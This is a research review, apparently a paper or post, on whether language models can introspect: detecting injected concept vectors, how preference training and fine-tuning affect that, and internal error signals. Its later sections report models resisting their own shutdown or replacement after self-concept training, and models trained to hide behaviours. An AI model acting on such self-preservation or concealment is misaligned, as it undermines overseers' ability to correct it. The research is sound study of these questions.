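The upside-down V is much weaker in the base model, and layer 45 has no special role there. Macar and colleagues conclude that post-training develops the gating mechanism. That is plausible, but they analyzed both models with transcoders trained on the post-trained one, so a gate that the base model encodes differently could look weak. The layer replacements don't settle this either, because the base model's answers barely depended on the injection, which left little detection to remove. The link from preference training to these gates is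 also an inference, because the comparison covers Google's whole post-training recipe and they did not trace the circuit in Olmo before and after DPO.

### Signs of a hidden ability

Several small interventions raise detection sharply, which suggests that the finished model already had most of what detection requires. Post-trained models, for example, have an internal direction associated with declining harmful requests. Removing it raised Gemma's detection rate at injection strength 2 from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false positive rate from 0% to 7.3%. The gap between hits and false positives also widened in four other models. The largest gain at any setting was 58.2 points for Gemma but only 14.6 for Olmo 3.1. Removing a random direction had no comparable effect.

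Macar and colleagues suggest that refusal training teaches models to deny having thoughts, which hides detections they could otherwise report. The gates still showed the upside-down V after refusal was removed, so they seem to be separate from refusal.

Their DPO runs on finished models used about 1,000 preference pairs each and fit this idea. At strength 2, pairs that favoured affirming internal states raised detection in four of the five models, and pairs whose chosen answers claimed only a functional counterpart to a human state raised it in all five. False positives stayed near zero in both cases. Pairs favouring an emotional style greatly increased false positives, while pairs favouring tentative wording had no effect. The important difference was therefore between affirming and denying inner states.

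Ordinary post-training also changes when a model makes such claims. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, asked the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 the same questions after each training stage. SFT made the model speak in the first person as an AI by default, and preference training then suppressed other affirmations. The finished model denied being conscious in 23 of 25 answers. When told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it said it was conscious in 19 of 25, compared with 3 of 25 after SFT. The later stages therefore made its answers depend more on how the question was asked. A drop in false positives could come from a learned habit of denial, though these questions don't test whether a model can detect anything.

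Macar and colleagues also trained a bias vector, which they added to Gemma's activations at layer 29 on every trial. They trained it on 400 concepts to make the model say briefly and correctly whether it detected an injection. On 100 other concepts, it raised detection by 74.7 percentage points with no false positives. Because the vector is the same on every trial, it can't by itself indicate whether an injection has occurred, so the network must already have had that information without fully using it.

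The vector partly promotes "YES", and the top gate matters less when the vector is in place. The vector didn't improve self-knowledge in general. Gemma became worse at recognising that someone else had written part of its answer, with detection falling from 36.3% to 16.1%, and less likely to mention hints that had changed its answers to multiple-choice questions. Macar and colleagues attribute these effects to a shorter, more assertive style.

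Pearson-Vogel and colleagues looked for the hidden signal inside their Qwen model. They injected a concept vector while the model read the first turn of a conversation and removed it before asking about the injection, so the answer had to depend on what the model had stored from that turn. They traced the signal with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an intermediate layer to see what the model would predict there. The injection covered layers 21 to 42 of 64, but the signal appeared only around layer 48. Near layer 60, the probability of "yes" approached 100% in some conditions, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers.

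The document on AI introspection raised this model's detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9% and its false positive rate only from 0.2% to 0.8%, but other prompts worked as well or better. When the researchers asked only whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", the average of the correct rates on injection and control trials was 68% with no document and 84% with meaningless filler text. The introspection document helped Qwen but lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

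The paper suggests that post-training, pretraining or an unfamiliar kind of question might cause the late suppression, but it tests none of these explanations. Comparing the base model with the post-trained one would be the obvious next step.

### Separating sensitivity from threshold

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates the ability to detect something from the willingness to say yes. Suppose the evidence on each trial is a single number and the model says yes when it exceeds a threshold. On control trials the number follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An injection moves the mean to $d'$ ("d-prime") without changing the spread. If $H$ is the hit rate, $F$ the false positive rate and $z$ the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, then

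$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad \text{threshold} = -z(F)$$

Moving the threshold changes both rates but leaves $d'$ the same. Macar and colleagues do not report $d'$, so the last two columns below are new calculations from their published rates. They observed no false positives in the post-trained model, and $z(0)$ is infinite, so the table uses two possible values for the true false-positive rate.

| Gemma 3 27B | Hits (%) | False positives (%) | $d'$ | Threshold |
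|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | about 40 | 42.3 | −0.06 | 0.19 |
| Post-trained | 10.8 | 1 (assumed) | 1.09 | 2.33 |
| Post-trained | 10.8 | 0.1 (assumed) | 1.85 | 3.09 |
| Refusal direction removed | 63.8 | 7.3 | 1.81 | 1.45 |

The base model's sensitivity is essentially zero, so changing its threshold could not produce the post-trained model's answers. Google's post-training therefore made the answers more sensitive to injections. Removing the refusal direction may have changed only the threshold, which would be the case if the post-trained model's true false positive rate were about 0.12%. If the true rate were 1%, the removal would have raised sensitivity as well. Showing that the rate is below 0.12% would take about 2,500 control trials with no false positives.

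The rate also depends on details of the prompt. Macar and colleagues calculated it for prompts labelled "Trial 1" to "Trial 10". With the label "Trial 30", the model reliably reported an injected thought about apples when no thought had been injected.

The bias vector probably did more than move the threshold. A gain of 74.7 points means the hit rate started no higher than 25.3% and ended no lower than 74.7%. If only the threshold had moved, a false positive rate of 0.1% would have risen to at least 4%, but the researchers observed no false positives. Either the original rate was far below 0.1% or the vector also helped the network use its evidence. On the test of prefilled text, however, $d'$ calculated from the published rates fell from 1.24 to 0.88, so the vector made the model worse at telling the two kinds of text apart and also raised its threshold for reporting a prefill.

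These values are approximate. Gemma's detection rate varies widely by concept, so a single $d'$ averages over very different cases. The researchers also made new concept vectors for each version of the model, so the same nominal strength may not produce the same disturbance in each.

Here $d'$ describes only the model's answers, which may not reflect all the information inside the network. For Qwen, treating the average probabilities as rates gives a $d'$ of 0.13 by default and 2.15 with the document, although the weights did not change. The gain from base to post-trained Gemma could likewise come from better use of information that was already there, as the Olmo 3 base model's success at locating altered sentences suggests.

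For Olmo 3.1, the published table gives only the hit rate minus the false positive rate. After SFT, this difference was −11.5 points, which corresponds to a $d'$ between about −0.3 and −0.5 for any false positive rate from 20% to 90%. After DPO, the difference was +9.8 points and false positives were near zero. That corresponds to a $d'$ of 1.1 if the true false positive rate was 1%, and 1.8 if it was 0.1%. If these figures are taken at face value, sensitivity rose at the DPO stage.

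The negative value after SFT is a reason for caution, though, because it would mean that injections weakened the evidence for an injection. Incoherent replies, which count as "no", may explain part of it. Injections may also mainly make answers noisier, which would violate the assumption of equal spread. If an injection left the mean of the evidence unchanged but multiplied its standard deviation by 2.4, the results would depend entirely on the threshold.

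| False positives (%) | Hits (%) | Difference (points) | Similar Olmo result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92 | 72 | −20 | DPO with reversed labels, −21.8 |
| 70 | 58.6 | −11.4 | SFT, −11.5 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | DPO with shuffled labels, +0.6 |
| 0.6 | 14.7 | +14.1 | standard DPO run, +14.4 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | +9.8 | official DPO, +9.8 |

The false positive rates in this second table are invented to fit the differences, and five matches are not hard to get when each has its own adjustable threshold. The noise explanation could be wrong, but it reproduces the pattern without any detector, so the difference scores alone can't show that DPO built one. If it is right, the SFT checkpoint claimed a detection on well over 60% of control trials, which anyone with the raw results could check.

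With its refusal direction removed, Gemma detected 63.8% of injections with only 7.3% false positives. Noise around an unchanged mean can't explain this result, because it can raise the rate of a rare answer towards 50% but not beyond it.

### A general push towards yes

*Introspection or confusion?* (Godet, 2025) gives a reason to take the noise explanation seriously. Godet injected vectors into Mistral 22B and several smaller models, then asked either whether they detected an injected thought or whether they believed that 1 + 1 = 3. Stronger injections raised the logit for "Yes" relative to "No" in much the same way for both questions. Godet attributes this to a strong disturbance pulling the difference between the two logits towards zero, so that a model that would have said no sometimes says yes. The same effect would make a model that usually says yes do so less often, which is the reversal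 seen in Olmo.

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found an even closer match in Llama 3.1 8B. Across 40 combinations of layer and injection strength, the shift towards "yes" on the detection question had a correlation of 0.999 with the shift on factual questions whose answer was no. At the first layer, the model seemed to detect strong injections with 97.3% accuracy, but the same injections pushed the factual answers towards "yes" just as much. *Introspection or entropy?* raises the same objection to results from other open models.

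The usual evidence against a general shift toward "yes", that larger models don't start agreeing with obvious falsehoods, is weaker than it looks because a large change in the logits barely affects a probability that starts close to zero. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that injections changed the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points on factual questions with clear answers. With the helpful document, the injection multiplied the odds of "yes" on the detection question by about 80. The same factor would raise a probability of 0.001% to only 0.08%, a change still below 0.2 percentage points.

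The results from different prompts answer the objection better. Without the document, the probability of "yes" rose only from 0.2% to 0.3%, whereas multiplying the odds by 80 would have raised it to about 14%. The effect therefore depends on what the model has read about the question. Injections also shifted answers to some confusing factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 points. Answers to the detection question shifted by at most 39.1 points, so uncertainty may account for a good part of that shift.

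Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used controls that resemble the detection question more closely. They asked Qwen3 235B whether someone had injected thoughts into another model, whether it felt as though it had hands, and whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, injections made the model say yes about another model as often as about itself. At one of the better settings, it said yes to the hands question 29% of the time and to the cow question 16.3% of the time. Its detection rate for injections into itself was higher than either, so a general push towards yes explains only part of the effect.

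Evidence from the circuit in Gemma also suggests that detection depends on more than how far a vector points in a single "yes" direction. If it depended only on that, reversing the vector should reverse its effect. Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that the model usually detected and injected the difference between their vectors in each direction. Both directions triggered detection in 23.3% of these pairs, compared with 3.2% of pairs of concepts the model usually missed.

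Asking where an injection is, instead of whether there is one, avoids the problem, because a general push towards yes doesn't favour any particular sentence. Godet later tried such a localisation test and found above-chance accuracy. Hahami and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, whose yes-or-no answers had shown no detection. When they injected a concept into one of ten sentences, the model picked the right one up to 88% of the time, against 10% by chance. It also picked the stronger of two injections up to 83% of the time.

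However, the model could do this only for injections in early layers, and its accuracy fell to chance beyond about layer 8 of 32. Gemma and Claude, by contrast, detect injections made more than halfway through the network, so detecting an injection and locating it may rely on different mechanisms. The Olmo base model can also locate altered sentences, so success on this task doesn't by itself support the claim that preference training builds a detector.

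### Reports that bypass the state

Morris and Plunkett raise a different objection, which they call causal bypassing. An intervention might produce an accurate report without acting through the state being reported. Naming an injected concept is clearly open to this objection. According to Macar and colleagues, Morris and Plunkett consider the detection question the strongest existing test against causal bypassing.

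For some concepts, however, a vector could encourage a confident "yes" without the network registering anything unusual. The vectors that Gemma detects tend to lie further along a direction associated with "facts" and "knowledge" than those it misses, which lie closer to "confused" and "ambiguous". Adding this direction during ordinary prompts made the model more assertive.

Macar and colleagues estimated how much of the effect this direction could explain by swapping parts of the concept vectors. They took concepts the model usually detected and replaced each vector's value along this direction with that of a missed concept, which lowered detection from 66.1% to 39.0%. When they kept that value and swapped everything else, detection fell to 44.4%. Assertiveness may therefore account for a large share of the detections, but other parts of the vectors matter about as much.

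### Detecting that something is wrong

A model might also detect a disturbance without knowing what it is. Lederman and Mahowald tested 821 concepts on Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen's detection rate peaked at 53.9%, but it never named the right concept on more than 13.9% of trials, averaged over injection strengths. When it named a wrong one, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. If the model could read the content of an injection, its mistakes should resemble the injected concept. (Neither model gave a false positive, but with only 30 control trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama, true rates of up to about 10% and 6% remain possible.)

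They also changed the model's earlier reply from "Ok." to the name of the concept, such as "Bread." This change improved naming more than detection at every layer tested. They conclude that the model detects that something is unusual, then works out or guesses the concept by other means. The Gemma circuit fits this conclusion well, since carriers for many concepts feed the same gates.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found some evidence that detection and naming are connected. Across 24 prompts, those that made Qwen better at detecting an injection also tended to make it better at choosing the concept from a list, with a correlation of 0.68. But the correlations in two larger models were 0.23 and 0.19, and neither was significant. The researchers also acknowledge that the model could pick the right concept because the effects of the injection persist, even if it doesn't recognise that there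 was an injection.

The signal may not even be specific to changes in activations. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, some trials used a prompt saying that the model was obsessed with a concept and left its activations unchanged. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported these trials as injected thoughts. Even with "textual manipulation" as a third option, the models couldn't reliably tell the two cases apart. In Lederman and Mahowald's controls, putting "Bread." in the model's earlier reply caused no false positives, so not every oddity has this effect.

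These experiments all used finished models, so they help to describe what the detector does but not which training stage produced it.

### A test that doesn't depend on the threshold

The most useful measurement would be a forced choice in which the model says which of two sentences contains an injection, with each sentence receiving it equally often. A greater willingness to say yes couldn't raise accuracy, and noise with no consistent direction would leave it at 50%. If $p$ is the proportion of correct choices, the sensitivity is $d'=\sqrt{2}\,z(p)$. The 83% that Hahami and colleagues found for comparing strengths would correspond to a $d'$ of about 1.35.

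Researchers should run this test on the Olmo SFT and DPO checkpoints, and on the small training runs with shuffled labels and with SFT on the chosen answers. They should inject at layer 25, as in the original runs, because success at the earliest layers wouldn't be evidence of the same ability. A rise in accuracy after DPO but not after the other kinds of training would be strong evidence that the contrast between chosen and rejected answers had improved the detector itself.

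If accuracy stayed the same, the yes-or-no trials could show whether DPO had at least connected existing information to the answer. Researchers could subtract the logit for "no" from the logit for "yes" on each trial, then calculate how often the difference is larger on an injection trial than on a control, before and after DPO. They could use unrelated questions to measure how much of any increase came from a general push towards yes. An increase specific to the detection question would mean that DPO had built the connection, while no increase would mean that it had mainly changed the threshold.

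For now, it seems most likely that preference training newly connects information the model already has about altered activations to its yes-or-no answer. The Olmo base model already has some of this information, and in Gemma the gates that use such information to answer yes or no are much weaker before post-training.

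## Can supervised fine-tuning teach the same ability?

In the Olmo 3.1 runs, SFT on the chosen answers did not improve the model's ability to tell injection trials from controls. But those answers were about code, mathematics and everyday requests. Researchers can also write supervised examples about the model itself. For instance, they can inject a concept while the model processes a prompt and use the concept's name as the target answer.

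The two kinds of data create very different incentives. Suppose a prompt lists ten sentences, researchers alter the activations on one of them at random, and the target answer is its number. The text is the same wherever the alteration falls. A model that ignores the alteration can do no better than give each number a probability of 0.1, for a loss of $\ln 10\approx 2.30$ nats, while a model that uses it can bring the loss to zero. If $x$ is the text, $z$ the alteration and $y$ the target, the possible gain from using the alteration is

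$$H(y\mid x)-H(y\mid x,z)$$

which is the entropy of the target given the text alone, minus its entropy given both the text and the alteration.

Generic data offers no such gain, because nobody alters the activations during training. Generic preference pairs don't either, so if DPO on them improves detection, the improvement is a by-product of learning something else. An objective may therefore be enough to teach an ability when the labels require it, but not produce it as a by-product of learning something else.

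### Detecting injected vectors

In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) used SFT to teach seven instruction-tuned models (7 to 70 billion parameters) to report injections. They made vectors for 500 concepts, much as Lindsey did, and added them at the last token of the prompt, about two thirds of the way through the network. In half of the detection examples, the model had to report the injection and name the concept. In another quarter, the prompt suggested a different concept from the injected one. The rest had either a random vector or no injection, and the correct answer for both was no. Half of all the training data consisted of ordinary instructions, to preserve the models' other abilities.

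On 121 concepts left out of training, Qwen 2.5 32B's detection rate rose from 7.9% to 95.5%, and it named the right concept on 71.2% of trials. None of the seven models gave a false positive in the main test. Llama 3 8B reached only 43.3% detection and 29.1% identification, and it isn't clear why the models differ so much.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa expected detection to be learnable because an injection shifts the activations along a fixed direction. If activations otherwise vary normally with covariance $\Sigma$, the best detector has a sensitivity of

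$$d'=\alpha\sqrt{v^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}v}$$

This grows in proportion to the injection strength $\alpha$. Gemma 2 9B detected 0% of injections at strength 0.5, 56% at strength 1 and 94% at strength 2. This rise is too steep for the formula, although the paper cites it as support. When fitted to the two higher rates, the formula predicts 29% detection at strength 0.5 and false positives on about 11% of control trials.

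The detector also responds only to certain directions. The model detected vectors made by other methods for the same concepts if they pointed roughly the same way as the training vectors. It detected 64% at a cosine similarity of 0.70, but only 1% to 3% at 0.29. Fonseca Rivera and Africa conclude that the model did not learn to detect anomalies in general. This is partly because the training taught it to answer no to random vectors.

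To find the mechanism, they compared Gemma 2 9B's activations at each layer with and without an injection. They averaged the last-layer differences over the training concepts to get a shared detection direction. For 18 held-out concepts, the cosine similarity between the difference and this direction rose steadily from about 0.2 at the injection layer to about 0.75 at the last. So vectors for different concepts rotate towards a common direction as they pass through the network. Switching off individual attention heads had almost no effect, so the process seems to involve much of the network.

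An affine map, $\hat\Delta = Av+b$, predicted the difference at the last layer from the injected vector $v$ with a cosine similarity of 0.85 on held-out concepts, compared with 0.44 for rescaling $v$. But predicting the shared direction every time would score about 0.75, so most of the map's accuracy could come from the constant $b$. Adding the predicted difference at the last layer gave a detection probability of 0.503, almost the same as the 0.502 for a real injection, while adding the raw concept vector there gave 0.326. This suggests that the rotated vector causes the report, although 0.5 is oddly low for a model that reports about 90% of injections.

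The training had serious side effects. Without any steering, the trained Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of 100 harmful requests, up from 1% before training. Gemma 2 9B's score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Detecting steering also did not help the models resist it. In all five models tested, vectors that promoted wrong answers to factual questions succeeded more often after training.

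Fonseca Rivera and Africa attribute the loss of refusals to fine-tuning in general, which often weakens them. But removing Gemma 3 27B's refusal direction greatly raised its detection rate, so training a model to report injections might work partly by weakening refusal. Training a copy on the ordinary instructions alone would help separate the two explanations.

### Locating an injection

In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) trained Llama models to say which of ten sentences contained an injection, which avoids the bias towards answering yes. They computed the loss only on the sentence number, and got the best results by injecting concept vectors at a randomly chosen layer for each example.

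| Model | Location before (%) | Location after (%) | Strength before (%) | Strength after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 9.6 | 60.6 | 30.2 | 47.8 |
| Llama 3B | 14.4 | 34.7 | 41.6 | 42.5 |
| Llama 8B | 16.8 | 28.3 | 44.1 | 48.1 |
| Guessing | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 |

These figures are averages over many layers and injection strengths. The smallest model's accuracy at locating injections rose about sixfold, while the larger models gained less. Training the smallest model on random vectors instead of concept vectors raised its accuracy to only 14.9%.

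The strength columns show how well the models choose the stronger of two injections, a task they never trained on. Hahami and colleagues argue that the improvement shows a general mechanism for reading changes in activations. When training also required the smallest model to name the concept, its average reached 52.2%, barely better than guessing. But at its best layer and strengths, the same model went from 49.9% to 100%, so the training did carry over under some conditions.

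This training doesn't teach a model to decide whether an injection happened, because every example contains one and the answer already begins with the statement that the model detects it. The location may also be fairly easy to detect. Rubin and colleagues trained a probe on an untrained Olmo 3 32B, whose weights were still random, and in 37.2% of cases it correctly identified which of nine sentences had been altered. Attention carries traces of an injection to later tokens even in an untrained network, so SFT may only need to connect such a trace to the right number.

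### Predicting and describing behaviour

Other experiments teach models about their own behaviour without altering any activations. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict a property of their own answer to a prompt, such as its second character. They ran SFT on 30,000 examples whose targets came from the model's actual answers. On datasets left out of training, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

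In principle, another model could learn to predict a target model's behaviour from the training data, so Binder and colleagues trained other models on the same facts. Each target model still predicted itself better than the others did. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o did. When further fine-tuning changed a model's behaviour, its predictions shifted to match, although the new data contained no examples of such predictions.

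The model may be simulating itself, by computing the answer internally and then identifying the requested property. *Can LLMs Introspect?* accepts that this would use information unavailable to other models, but argues that it doesn't require the model to represent its own states. The ability is also narrow. Training didn't enable models to predict properties of long outputs such as stories, or help them with related tests of self-awareness.

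SFT may sometimes produce self-prediction without being designed to. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to answer 500 ordinary questions with one of 50 arbitrary labels as the first or second word. Afterwards, the model was better at predicting its first or second word, although it had never trained on questions about itself. This is weak evidence, because the model has to see the original question to make the prediction and could output only the 50 labels, so it could ignore the part about itself and give the label it had learned. Binder and colleagues avoided this problem by asking about properties of the answer instead of the answer itself.

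More surprisingly, Betley and colleagues found that models trained only on examples of a behaviour can also describe it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* recounts that one model trained on insecure code could state that its code was insecure. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) showed in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* that this requires little change to a model. They fine-tuned models using the smallest possible LoRA adapter, in a single layer. The models' descriptions matched their training in all answers about taking risks and 85% of answers about insecure code. Using a single steering vector instead worked about as well.

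That vector could cause the behaviour and the description separately. A direction for risk-taking might make a model choose risky options and also answer "risk" when asked what it prefers, without observing its own choices. Bozoukov and colleagues conclude that self-awareness is specific to each domain, because the vectors for risk and insecure code were dissimilar and neither worked well in the other domain. But a risk vector shouldn't make a model call its code insecure unless it also makes the code insecure, so the test can't rule out a shared mechanism for describing behaviour.

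Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence for a shared mechanism in *Introspection Adapters*. They gave hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B different behaviours, then trained a single LoRA adapter that made each copy describe its own behaviour. They applied the adapter to the 56 models in AuditBench, a benchmark of models trained to hide a behaviour, and got at least one correct description from 50 of them. Since the adapter is the same each time, any information specific to a model must come from that model.

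Shenoy and colleagues followed SFT with DPO, which favoured accurate reports over invented ones, but SFT alone also worked. With an adapter trained only by SFT, Qwen3 14B correctly described held-out behaviours 77.3% of the time, compared with under 10% without the adapter.

### Explanations that follow changes in behaviour

Fixed training examples have an obvious weakness, which is that they describe the model as it was before training. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested whether this matters. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions containing a hint and trained it to say how its answer would change without the hint. They took the correct explanations from the original model's behaviour and minimised

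$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(e\mid q)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\big]$$

where $q$ is the question about the model, $e$ the explanation and $\pi_0$ the original model. Despite the KL term, the model's ordinary answers still shifted slightly.

The explanations followed this shift. When the old and new behaviour required different explanations, the model's explanation fitted its new behaviour 79% of the time. The effect also appeared with moral judgements (82%) and refusals (63%). Without the KL term, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

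Guo and colleagues also trained a model to give arbitrary answers to nonsense questions, without showing it any explanations of those answers. It could still explain them with 90.5% accuracy. A second model, with the same explanation training but no nonsense questions, could explain the first model's answers only at chance.

To see how the network does this, they copied activations from one prompt into another, one layer and token at a time. Copies that shifted the answer tended to shift the explanation too, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.527 for the model trained without the KL term. The explanation therefore seems to reuse some of the computation that produces the answer. This is among the best evidence that SFT can teach a model more than fixed statements about itself.

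The conditions for this effect are less clear. When Guo and colleagues continually regenerated the training explanations and made some of them wrong at random, the effect appeared only if at least about 70% matched the model's current behaviour. Yet it also appeared when Qwen was trained on explanations of Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour, which agreed with Qwen's own on only 53% of examples. Random errors may do more harm than explanations of another model's consistent behaviour.

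### Training a model to say what it is

SFT can also teach models to make claims about themselves that nobody can check against an internal state. Chua and colleagues trained models to claim to be conscious. *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) reports that this training changed the models' preferences about matters such as shutdown, monitoring, memory and autonomy.

Hao and Ho instead varied what "I" refers to. They trained five open-weight models on 1,200 short dialogues for each of five definitions, such as "You ARE your weight file". The dialogues stated when the self continues or ends, but contained no preferences, intentions or claims of consciousness. The researchers then asked the models whether to approve various changes.

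| "I" refers to | Proposed change | Rise in refusals to approve (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Replace them and delete every copy | 45 |
| The running process | End it and start another | 52 |
| The model family | Retire the whole series | 27 |
| The goal | Replace it | 8 |
| The preferences | Replace them | 24 |

Refusals of changes to something other than the trained self fell in 14 of 20 combinations, so the models did not become more protective in general. Models taught that they were their weights approved their own shutdown and replacement by an identical copy 74% of the time, but approved replacement by an unrelated model only 18% of the time.

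These results fit the view that post-training adjusts a character. Pretraining text contains many characters who object to being ended, so a model that learns what would end it may infer that its own character would object too. It could infer this without access to its own internal states. The experiment measured only choices in written scenarios.

### Whether taught and emergent abilities share a mechanism

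It is debatable whether fine-tuning creates these abilities or makes existing ones usable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, favours the view that it refines a latent ability. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that models often can't describe their internal features without fine-tuning, but that a small amount is enough. This suggests that much of the machinery already exists. So does the finding that training a single bias vector improved detection in Gemma 3 27B. However, *Can LLMs Introspect?* warns that fine-tuning might give a model a mechanism that works for only one task.

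Fonseca Rivera and Africa suggest that SFT redirected an existing process in Gemma 2 9B towards a new output, and some evidence supports this. Even without the detection training, the model transformed injected vectors in a predictable way, and an affine map fitted to this transformation reached a cosine similarity of 0.79 on held-out concepts. But the direction this map predicted didn't trigger reports in the trained model. Gemma had already been through Google's post-training, so the existing process could have come from preference training as well as pretraining.

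There is also reason to expect the mechanisms to differ. The gates in Gemma 3 27B respond whether researchers add a concept vector or subtract it. A detector tuned to one set of directions, like the one SFT taught, should respond less when the vector points the opposite way. Subtracting the training vectors would be a simple first test.

A fuller test would train two copies of the Olmo SFT checkpoint, one with DPO on generic pairs and the other with SFT on labelled injections. Researchers could check whether each copy also succeeds on the kinds of vectors and questions on which the other succeeds. They could then find the features that each copy needs for detection and ablate the corresponding features in the other. If this lowered detection in both copies, but ablating equally active control features did not, the two abilities would probably share a mechanism. If each set of features mattered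 only in its own copy, targeted SFT would have taught a different way of detecting injections from the one DPO produces.

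## Do the objectives leave different representations of error?

The training objectives might also affect a model's internal signals of its own errors differently. SFT trains a model only on answers worth imitating, whereas in RL the model writes both right and wrong answers, and training makes the right ones more likely and the wrong ones less likely. RL might therefore leave a clearer internal difference between right and wrong answers.

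*CLUE* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) concludes that RL produces cleanly separated representations of correct and incorrect reasoning, and that models trained by SFT largely lack them. Its method is simple and often works, but its comparison of training objectives is weak.

### Clustering right and wrong reasoning

Reasoning models write out their working between two markers before they answer. CLUE takes the hidden state at each layer $l$ at the closing marker and subtracts the one at the opening marker. Call the difference $\Delta_l$. Liang and colleagues averaged these differences over 10,000 correct solutions to competition mathematics problems, which gives $R_l$, and over 10,000 incorrect ones, which gives $W_l$. In a model with $L$ layers, a new solution counts as correct if

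$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_l \lVert \Delta_l - R_l\rVert \;<\; \frac{1}{L}\sum_l \lVert \Delta_l - W_l\rVert$$

The method can also choose among solutions. The researchers sampled 64 solutions to each test problem, ranked them by distance to the correct average, and took a majority vote among the closest 16. The table compares this with a majority vote among all 64 on two years of the AIME mathematics exam and on GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions.

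| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | GPQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-1.5B (RL) | 56.7 → 70.0 | 36.7 → 43.3 | 44.4 → 44.4 |
| Polaris-4B (RL) | 80.0 → 80.0 | 80.0 → 83.3 | 56.6 → 59.6 |
| DeepSeek-8B (distilled) | 90.0 → 93.3 | 83.3 → 86.7 | 61.1 → 62.6 |

Each AIME exam has 30 problems, so Nemotron's 2024 gain is four problems and the other AIME gains are one or two. DeepSeek made the 8-billion-parameter model with SFT, training a Qwen model on reasoning text from a larger model. This model gained on all three tests, so a model doesn't seem to need RL of its own to have a usable signal.

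The claim about objectives comes from a separate test on AIME 2024 that compared two RL-tuned models, Nemotron and Polaris, with two distilled or SFT-based models, DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-4B. Reranking with their own hidden states barely helped the SFT-based models, if at all. Liang and colleagues then ran the RL-tuned models on the SFT-based models' solutions and used the resulting hidden states to rerank them. Nemotron's hidden states raised DeepSeek-7B's accuracy from 76.7% to 80.0%, and Polaris's gave Qwen3-4B 83.3%, compared with 80.0% when Qwen3-4B reranked its own solutions, a difference of one problem in each case.

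The four models also differ in size, training data and starting point, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the objective. The closest pair is Qwen3-4B and Polaris-4B, which is Qwen3-4B with further RL. Even if the difference is real, a signal that detects errors in another model's solutions may reflect the quality of the text rather than the reading model's own errors.

The separation isn't uniformly strong in the RL-tuned models either. On AIME 2024, CLUE classified 81.1% of Polaris's solutions correctly, but 79.2% of those solutions were right, so labeling every solution right would have done almost as well. For Nemotron, it classified 80.9% correctly, whereas labeling every solution wrong would have scored 55%.

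### Error signals in other models

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) found error signals in all nine models they tested, which had 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They trained a probe on the hidden state at the end of a written solution to predict whether the answer was wrong. They measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong solution gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. In cross-validation, AUROC ranged from 0.669 to 0.977, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

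Yuan and colleagues describe one of the nine, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, as RL-trained and report a strong error signal in it, with a probe score of 0.852 on new problems. But DeepSeek trained this model by SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model. It also appears to be the "DeepSeek-7B" that Liang and colleagues use as an example of weak separation after SFT, so the two papers probably give the same model different training labels and report conflicting results for it.

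In the best-known results, which are for Qwen2.5-3B, the probe scored 0.953 on complete solutions and 0.787 after only the first step of reasoning. A classifier using the words of that first step scored 0.590. The two probe scores come from different sets of problems. On the 89 problems in the first-step test, the probe scored only 0.800 on complete solutions, so nearly all the information it detected was present after the first step.

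Many of the errors had presumably not happened yet at that point, so the probe must be detecting something that predicts failure, probably how difficult the problem is for the model.

### Difficulty can look like error detection

Suppose half the questions are easy, with 90% of answers right, and half are hard, with 30% right. A probe that detects only whether a question is hard knows nothing about any particular answer. However, 75% of the right answers come from easy questions and 87.5% of the wrong ones come from hard questions. Counting ties as half, its AUROC is

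$$0.875\times0.75+\tfrac12\,(0.875\times0.25+0.125\times0.75)\approx0.81$$

If further training raises accuracy on the easy questions to 99% and changes nothing else, the same probe scores 0.88. An objective can therefore appear to improve a model's representation of error just by changing which questions the model gets wrong.

Comparing several answers to the same question removes this problem. When Yuan and colleagues made this comparison, wrong solutions had higher error scores on average in several models. The difference was 0.55 to 0.69 standard deviations in three of them but only 0.13 in Qwen2.5-14B. In the distilled DeepSeek model, wrong solutions had slightly lower scores, though only 14 problems had both right and wrong solutions.

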